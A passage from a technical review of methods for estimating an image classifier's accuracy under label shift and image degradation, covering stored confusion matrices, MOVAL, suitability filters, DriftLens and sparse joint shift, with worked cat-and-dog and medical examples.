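They also ran two controlled tests on detecting fluid around the lungs. In the first, they added white bars to the images, usually those showing the disease, and the classifier learned to rely on the bars. As they made the bars appear with the disease less often in the test images, the true performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not by enough, so they overestimated performance the most when the classifier was failing.

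In the second test, only the share of patients with the disease changed, from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. The methods that estimate the whole matrix followed the changes in precision better than the older methods did, but still had large errors. Their estimates of recall also changed, although the true recall had stayed the same.

### Why a change in prevalence does such damage

The methods fail because they store precision, which changes whenever the class mix does, rather than recall, which stays the same under label shift.

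Take a classifier that detects 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 38%, its precision is 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.062), or about 85%. At 5%, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. Suppose the threshold for positive predictions lets through 91% of the true positives and 50% of the false ones. At the original prevalence this gives the correct figure of 85%. At 5%, it gives

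0.32 × 0.91 + 0.68 × 0.50 = 63%

The estimate moves in the right direction but covers less than half the distance.

The linear system handles this case exactly. Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 5%, the classifier should produce 140 positives. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (140 − 100) / 0.8 = 50 diseased patients, of whom the classifier detects 45, so the precision is 45 / 140, or 32%. This ability to correct for prevalence is the strongest argument for using the stored matrix, but it depends on the matrix's error rates still holding for the new images. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining their estimators with methods that detect and identify the type of shift, and suggest adapting the model when prevalence has changed.

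### The class-specific estimators of October 2026

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, turned the class-specific approach of 2022 into a tool called MOVAL. It covers more measures than accuracy and can average several estimators. The classification tests used unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 95 corruptions each, and seven skin-lesion collections from other institutions. The researchers compared the averaged version with the best existing method for each measure. The errors are in percentage points:

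| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the area under the ROC curve measures how well the network ranks images of a class above the rest. Of the five measures, MOVAL predicts only accuracy closely. An average error of 16 points in the recall of a class is too large for most decisions about that class. The researchers also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure, so a user who has to choose without labelled test data may do worse. A single class-specific estimator, which applies thresholds after recalibration, predicted accuracy with an error of 2.9 points, so averaging was not necessary for that measure.

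One of the paper's own experiments casts doubt on its claim that the class-specific design is comparatively robust to changes in the mix of classes. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the class-specific corrections reduced the average error in the predicted accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but a prediction that far off has little value. The likely cause is again that the corrections depend on the predicted class.

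Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in scanner, protocol or site. They advise users to confirm its precision estimates with a modest labelled sample when the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed. They also caution that the corrections may not carry over if the relation between confidence and correctness changes.

### Deciding only whether the classifier is still good enough

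Some users only need to know whether the loss of accuracy exceeds their limit, and a method can sometimes determine that reliably even when its accuracy estimates are rough.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to check whether accuracy has fallen on the new images. The filter computes 12 signals from the network's output for each image, such as the confidence and the gap between the two highest scores. A logistic regression, trained on separate labelled images, converts these signals into the probability that the prediction is right. The filter averages these probabilities over the labelled test images and over the new images, then tests whether the average for the new images is lower by more than a tolerated margin m.

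The alarm tests in the previous section assume that nothing has changed until the data show otherwise. The suitability filter instead assumes that the classifier has become unacceptably worse. It returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is safer for a medical device, because when there are too few images the filter returns "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test would raise no alarm.

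The promised 5% error rate holds only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the regression overestimates accuracy by one point on the test images and by three on the new ones, the filter's five-point margin has to shrink to 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 points. Measuring these errors requires a small labelled sample from the new setting. The researchers did not make this adjustment in their experiments, and they set the margin to zero in the main ones.

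On satellite photos from different regions and years, the filter made the right decision 92% of the time and wrongly approved the classifier in 1.8% of the cases where it had become worse. It never approved the classifier in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had dropped by more than three points. This is encouraging, but the nearly 29,000 satellite experiments are far from independent because they reuse 46 sets of images and three trained networks in different combinations. Pouget and colleagues also say that their method does not address label shift.

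*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) handles a continuing stream of inputs by training a second model to estimate the first model's error on each one. The estimates can be poor as long as they rank most bad cases above most good ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the estimated error such that at most 20% of flagged inputs are false discoveries, meaning that their true error was low. In use, the system tracks the share of flagged inputs, subtracts the expected share of false discoveries and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds the original level plus a tolerance. The bound is valid at every moment, so the system can check it after each input.

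In an experiment with photos of faces, researchers used an image classifier known to do badly on blond men, and after 4,990 images they began showing it many more photos of them. The error estimator was weak, explaining about a third of the variation in the true error. The alarm still closely followed the version that used true labels, whereas an alarm based on the average estimated error came much later.

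The larger tests used tabular data. On US census data, each model was trained on one state's 2014 data and then tested on other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The guarantee against false alarms requires that false discoveries do not become more common after deployment. This condition held only about half the time, although the increase was usually below one percentage point. Because the method misses about half of the harmful shifts, it is useful as an extra warning, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

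### Grading severity by distance

DriftLens, which Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, grades severity in a different way. It compares the network's internal representations of new and old images, the lists of numbers from which the last layers compute the class scores. It shortens these lists and summarises each set of images by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers spread and vary together. The distance between the baseline b and the window w is

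‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_bΣ_w))

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If each list held a single number, this would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the mean rose from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the distance would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

DriftLens sets its alarm threshold by drawing 10,000 random windows from unchanged data, discarding the largest 1% of their distances and taking the largest that remains. It also computes a distance for each predicted class, which helps show which classes the change affects.

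DriftLens beat four standard statistical detectors in 15 of 17 test cases covering text, images and sound, and ran at least five times faster. Its distances also had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the amount of drift. But the amount of drift here is usually the percentage of new material in the window. In 13 of the 17 cases described in the preprint (Greco et al., 2024), the new material was a class or subtopic the classifier had never seen. Only one case used degraded images, made by blurring a growing part of each picture.

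A distance of 0.29 does not correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy. Engineers would have to fit a curve on labelled, degraded images to convert it, and the results of Guillory and colleagues suggest that such a curve does not transfer well. They tested a distance of the same type, which predicted accuracy on new synthetic corruptions as well as the difference of confidences did, with an error of 3.9 points for both, but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. A change in the mix of classes alone can also increase the distance. DriftLens is therefore a good choice for detecting unfamiliar images, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether the loss of accuracy stays within five points.

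### What a fair comparison would need

The main experiments in these papers leave out the linear-system method, and Tragoudas and colleagues reported no comparison with the other methods. The published errors are not directly comparable because the networks, images and shifts all differ.

A fair test would give every method the same network, the same labelled images and the degraded copies of those images. Otherwise the stored matrices and the fitted version of the difference of confidences would both have an advantage over a confidence threshold learned only from clean images.

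The test streams should combine several class mixes with several levels of degradation, including levels between the stored ones, because real collections often change in both ways at once. Ordinary moles made up 67% of the images in the training collection for the skin-lesion tests, but 99% in one of the collections from elsewhere. Researchers should also test types of degradation that have no stored matrix and report those results separately, since an average over types with and without a matrix would mostly reflect how many of each they had chosen.

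The main result should be the error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for windows of a few hundred to a few thousand images. Errors in each class's recall and the number of harmful windows each method would approve at a fixed tolerance also matter. The baselines would be assuming no change and using plain average confidence.

The linear-system method should do best when the class mix changes a lot and the degradation is one the engineers measured. When the degradation is unfamiliar, the confidence methods may well do better, because they don't have to assign the stream to one of the stored levels.

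## Shifts that the stored matrices do not describe

The candidate search always returns one of the stored levels, even when none of them describes the stream. Sometimes the leftover total-count error reveals the mistake. In other cases the error looks normal, and the system reports a plausible severity and class mix that are both wrong.

### Mixed severity

A candidate matrix assumes that every image in the window is equally degraded. Suppose instead that fog arrives halfway through a window of 1,000 images, so that half are clean and half are heavily degraded, with 350 cats and 150 dogs in each half. With the clean and heavy matrices from the earlier worked example, the expected counts are

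y₁ = (0.96 × 350 + 0.01 × 150) + (0.60 × 350 + 0.10 × 150) = 562.5

y₂ = (0.01 × 350 + 0.94 × 150) + (0.10 × 350 + 0.40 × 150) = 239.5

| Candidate | Cats | Dogs | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 583 | 249 | 832 | 168 |
| Moderate | 685 | 293 | 978 | 22 |
| Heavy | 874 | 380 | 1,254 | −254 |

The moderate candidate fits best by a wide margin. Its error of 22 images is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, so the system reports moderate degradation throughout. The system makes this mistake because the mixed stream behaves as if it had a single matrix, the average of the clean and heavy ones. That average is close to the moderate matrix, with 0.78 and 0.67 on the diagonal and 0.055 elsewhere, compared with 0.80, 0.70 and 0.05.

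The predicted accuracy may still be nearly right. Suppose the recalls for cats and dogs are 0.98 and 0.97 on clean images, 0.90 and 0.80 on moderately degraded ones, and 0.75 and 0.65 on heavily degraded ones. The system predicts an accuracy of 87%, and the true figure is 85%. But the true figure is an average of 97.7% before the fog and 72% after it, and a user who acts on individual predictions needs to know that accuracy fell to 72%.

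The estimate of the class mix is worse if severity depends on the class. If all 700 cats pass the camera at night, when images are heavily degraded, and all 300 dogs pass by day, the counts are 423 and 352. The moderate matrix again fits best, with an error of 33, but it gives 500 cats and 467 dogs, so the estimated share of cats is 52% instead of 70%.

Shorter windows help when severity changes over time. In the fog example, the system withholds about 18 predictions in the first half of the window and 180 in the second, while uniformly moderate degradation would give about 90 in each half. For the cats at night, the system could group the images by hour or brightness and choose a level for each group. Neither remedy works if severity varies from one image to the next for no recorded reason.

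### A degradation nobody simulated

If an unfamiliar degradation makes the network less confident, the stored matrix for some level of another degradation will often fit, as the blur matrices nearly did in the earlier tie. The estimate then gives the wrong type of degradation, but its severity may still be a useful warning.

A degradation is more dangerous when it makes the network wrong but leaves it confident. Suppose a tinted lens cover makes the network confidently label 20% of cats as dogs. The network counts 76% of cats correctly and withholds its predictions for the other 4%, and its results for dogs don't change. With 700 cats and 300 dogs, it counts 535 cats and 422 dogs. The clean matrix converts these counts to estimates of 553 cats and 443 dogs, with an error of 4 images. The system reports that the images are clean and predicts 97.6% accuracy, but the true accuracy is about 84%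 if half of the withheld cat predictions are right.

Engineers can't simulate every possible fault, but they can add a test on the images themselves. Roschewitz and colleagues used image features from a network trained on ImageNet without labels. With 250 images, features of this kind detected a change in the share of women among chest X-ray patients 85% of the time, while a test on the classifier's outputs detected it less than 5% of the time. Such a test would probably detect a tinted lens. It also reacts to harmless changes, so an alarm should lead to a check with labels and not directly to a severity estimate.

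### Simulated fog and real fog

A degradation that the engineers simulated may still look different outdoors. Tragoudas and colleagues used simulated fog both to measure their matrices and to test them, so their results provide no evidence about real fog.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' performance on simulated corruptions with their performance on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in bad conditions. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean that performance on the simulated corruptions perfectly predicts performance on the real images.

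| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Results on simulated frost predicted results on real fog better than results on simulated fog did. Averaged over all the simulated corruptions, the correlation with real conditions was high, and the paper accepts simulation for comparing models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which made the same kind of comparison at corruption level 3, goes further and concludes that researchers do not need to collect real images of bad conditions.

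That conclusion is too strong for stored matrices. The correlation would still be perfect if every model were 30 points less accurate in real snow than in simulated snow. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) offers similar evidence for blur, since every technique that improved accuracy on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures also improved it on 1,000 real blurry photos from Flickr. This supports using simulations to choose a network, but a stored matrix must contain the actual error rates.

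The class mix can hide a mismatch. Suppose real fog affects cats exactly as the moderate matrix predicts, but the network classifies only 60% of dogs correctly instead of 70%, and labels 10% of dogs as cats instead of 5%. In a window of 700 cats and 300 dogs, the moderate candidate's error is 23 images, which could be chance. With 300 cats and 700 dogs, it is 53 images, more than three standard deviations. Only the dogs contribute to the error, at 0.076 images each. If the error keeps growing with the share of dogs over many windows, the engineers should suspect the dogs' column.

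The direct remedy is to label some real foggy images. If the stored rate of 70% has negligible sampling error and the true rate on real foggy images is 60%, about 170 labelled images of dogs would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

### A new class

The effect of a new class depends on how confident the network is about it. Suppose a clean stream contains 630 cats, 270 dogs and 100 zebras. If the network confidently labels 95 of the zebras "dog" and withholds a label from the other 5, each zebra counts as almost one dog, and the clean matrix gives 629 cats and 371 dogs with no error.

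If the network is unsure about half of the zebras and confidently labels 40 of the rest "dog" and 10 "cat", the clean matrix gives 640 cats and 312 dogs. The error of 48 images is far outside the normal range for clean streams, so the degradation alarm goes off even though no image is degraded. A stored level about a quarter of the way from clean to moderate would fit almost perfectly, and the system would wrongly report a light haze.

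A test on image features, such as DriftLens, is the natural remedy here too.

### When the mix and the appearance change together

In practice, several things often change at once. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where the treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases.

The candidate search can handle a joint change in class mix and appearance if the new appearance matches a stored matrix, but no method can handle one without such a restriction. Suppose that every image in a collection shows a clear cat, a clear dog or a grey shape, and that 10% of the images of each class used to be grey. A new stream has 45% clear cats, 27% clear dogs and 28% grey shapes. A change in class mix alone can't explain this, because it would have left the grey share at 10%. But if both the mix and the appearance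 may have changed, the grey shapes could be any combination of cats and dogs, so the share of cats could be from 45% to 73%. If the network gets the clear images right and labels every grey shape "cat", its accuracy could be from 72% to 100%. More images or a better monitor would not narrow these ranges, because the images would be the same whichever class the grey shapes belonged to.

Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, prove a related result for monitors of physical systems such as power grids. If too many of the new operating conditions lie outside the range of the labelled records, a safe system and an unsafe one can produce identical data. In that case, a test that raises a false alarm for the safe system 5% of the time detects the unsafe one at most 5% of the time.

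The extreme case is a change in what the labels mean. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and list a new annotation policy among its causes. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, the images and predictions can all stay the same while the accuracy falls. Correcting for this shift may require relabeling some of the images.

### Assuming that only a few features change

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou restrict the joint change enough to make it solvable. Under their assumption, sparse joint shift, the labels and at most m of the d input features may change together. Write x_I for the features that change and x_R for the rest. Then

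P_new(x_R | x_I, y) = P_old(x_R | x_I, y)

If a disease becomes more common, mainly among older people, the frequency of the labels and their relation to age change. Among older patients who have the disease, the symptoms are still distributed as before.

The change is then identifiable if, whichever features are suspected of shifting, the distributions of the unaffected features are linearly independent across the labels. This condition plays the same role as an invertible confusion matrix. If symptoms were the same with and without the disease, we could not use them to estimate how common the disease had become in each age group. The condition also limits m to at most half the number of features, since otherwise there might be no unaffected features left to compare.

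For features with a limited number of values, their algorithm resembles the candidate search. It tries each possible set of changed features and reweights the old labelled data to match the new data as closely as possible. It then keeps the set with the smallest mismatch.

The researchers tested the new method on records of COVID-19 tests. In the old data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the new data, they raised the rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points, and the new method estimated a fall of 16.7. Black Box Shift Estimation, which gives every positive case the same weight regardless of age, estimated 26.3. KLIEP, which assumes strict covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

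They also trained models on one US state or year and tested them on others. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points. The new method has one version for continuous features and one for discrete.

| Data | New method, continuous | New method, discrete | Black Box Shift Estimation | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
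| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version did best throughout, while the discrete version did slightly worse than Black Box Shift Estimation on the insurance data. Errors tended to grow as more features changed at once. Under pure label shift, the method did slightly worse than Black Box Shift Estimation.

All of these tests used tabular data. Fog changes nearly every pixel, so the assumption fails if the features are pixels. It could still hold for a few measurements of each image, such as its brightness, its contrast and the hour it was taken. In the example of the cats at night, the network's errors at each level of darkness are the same as before, and only the darkness and the class mix have changed together.

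### Separating prevalence from the scanner

Roschewitz and colleagues classify shifts in medical images as changes in prevalence, appearance, or both. As described earlier, they resample the reference images to match the estimated prevalence and attribute any remaining difference to appearance. If the classifier's outputs on the reference and deployment images differed before the resampling but not after, they conclude that prevalence changed too.

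They repeated each test on 200 random samples and counted how often the answer was right:

| Change | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and appearance | 1,000 | 85% |

For joint changes of scanner and prevalence, the rate ranged from 77% on one chest X-ray collection to 100% on retinal photos.

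These are good results for a problem with no general solution, but they depend on how the scanners affect the classifier's outputs. The method estimates prevalence from those outputs, so if a new scanner alone produced more positive predictions, the first step would probably overestimate prevalence. The resampled reference images would then match the outputs, and the method would report a joint change. The scanner changes in these collections often had little effect on the outputs, which made this error less likely. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it doesn't measure severity.

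With labels from the new images, the two changes can be separated properly. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use the fact that KL divergence splits into two parts:

total change = change in class mix + change in appearance within classes

To test the appearance part, they train a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones and use it to estimate the divergence. They then shuffle the "old" and "new" tags among examples of the same true class and repeat the estimate many times. If the appearance hasn't changed, the real tags should give a similar estimate to the shuffled ones. Engineers with a small labelled sample could use the same test to compare real foggy images with the simulated ones behind a stored matrix.

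### What limits the damage

Methods that assume pure label shift can still be useful when the appearance also changes. RLSbench covers 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with 560 pairs of old and new data, most of them with an altered class mix. Garg and colleagues found that the accuracy of the estimated mix depended on the kind of appearance shift. For images and tables, adapting the network to the new data first improved the estimate. This is hard to do in a system that relies on stored matrices, because adapting the network makes the matrices obsolete.

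The RLSbench researchers called for a mathematical account of how the estimates fail. With two classes, it takes only a few lines. Let a and b be the stored shares of cats and dogs that the network labels "cat", a′ and b′ the real shares in the stream, and π the true share of cats. Solving with the old values gives an estimate that is wrong by

[π(a′ − a) + (1 − π)(b′ − b)] / (a − b)

The numerator is the average drift of the two classes, and the denominator is the separation between them. In the earlier foggy example, where using the clean matrix produced a false jump in the estimated share of cats, a fell from 0.98 to 0.95 and b rose from 0.03 to 0.30. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the error is 0.12 / 0.95, or 12.6 points. If we know the size of each drift but not its direction, the error can be at most 0.15 / 0.95, or 15.8 points. For a network with a separation of only 0.1, the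 same drift would put no useful limit on the error.

Zheng and colleagues prove a general version for two classes that allows any learned features as inputs and any distance from a broad family. Drift changes the apparent share of a class by at most the average drift divided by the separation. For more classes, a similar bound follows from the matrices. If the real matrix is B but the system uses A, the estimated counts are off by at most ‖(B − A)x‖ / σₘᵢₙ, where σₘᵢₙ is the smallest singular value of A.

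Nobody can measure the drift without labels, and it may be largest when it matters most. Zheng and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring, with stable and unstable motion as the two classes. Under two harmless changes in the external force, each class's features drifted on average by less than 4% of the distance between the classes. When the force became stronger and instability more common, the unstable class's features drifted by 45% to 100% of that distance.

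Unknown images mixed into the stream do limited damage as long as they are rare. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves this for the likelihood method. Suppose a share λ of the images comes from any other source, such as a new class, and let π now be the list of class shares among the remaining images. If the network's probabilities are exactly right for the known classes, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

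C × (Σⱼ|π̂ⱼ − πⱼ|)² ≤ λ + (n log(T/n) + ξ)/T

where n is the number of classes, T is the number of images and the constant C depends on how well separated the classes are. The bound holds whatever the unknown images look like. With ten classes and 1,000 images, the sampling term n log(T/n)/T is 0.046, so 1% of unknown images makes little difference to the bound. With 100,000 images, the sampling term is 0.0009 and the 1% dominates. A longer window therefore doesn't remove the effect of unknown images. Since the theorem gives no value for C, it describes how the error can grow but doesn't provide an interval for a real system.

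A companion result for small changes in appearance replaces λ with the square of the largest Hellinger distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between any class's assumed and real appearance.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

The simplest warning is a large error for even the best-fitting candidate, but engineers also have to check the sign of the errors. If the sign changes between neighbouring levels, the stream may only lie between them. If every candidate's error has the same sign, the stream lies outside the stored range. Suppose that in very thick fog the network counts only 30% of cats and 20% of dogs correctly, and confidently mistakes 10% of each for the other. With 700 cats and 300 dogs, even the heavy matrix accounts for only 596 of the 1,000 images. The system should then report that the degradation is worse than any stored level.

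A negative estimate for a class can reveal a bad fit even when the estimated total is right. Suppose 1,000 cats arrive with a degradation that makes the network unsure about them but rarely makes it mistake them for dogs, so it labels 850 as cats and 10 as dogs. The moderate matrix implies 1,066 cats and −62 dogs, which total 1,004. Chance would normally move the dog estimate by only about ten, so it is unlikely to explain the −62. The clean matrix gives a total that is 113 images too low, and the heavy matrix implies −343 dogs, so none of the three fits.

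These two checks miss the mixed stream of clean and foggy images. To detect it, the system can use the spare equations that come from counting the withheld predictions by class. The expected numbers come from subtracting the coefficient matrix from the full confusion matrix. With the recalls given for the mixed stream, they are:

| Prediction | Expected if all images are moderately degraded | Mixed stream |
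|---|---|---|
| "Cat", above threshold | 575 | 562.5 |
| "Dog", above threshold | 245 | 239.5 |
| "Cat", below threshold | 115 | 100 |
| "Dog", below threshold | 65 | 98 |

Three unknowns (the number of cats, the number of dogs and the severity) now have to fit four counts, which leaves one spare equation. Even with the best-fitting mix, the chi-squared statistic for the moderate matrix is about 19, above the 5% limit of 3.84 for one spare equation. A matrix a fifth of the way from moderate to heavy would fit better, but its statistic would still be about 7.7.

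If no candidate passes, the system should report that instead of the nearest level, and save some of the images for labelling. A candidate that passes may still be wrong. For example, the tinted lens would produce 20 withheld "cat" labels and 23 withheld "dog" labels, and the clean matrix predicts 20 and 19, so the clean matrix passes all three checks. Someone who controls the incoming images may also be able to keep the counts normal while the classifier makes mistakes.
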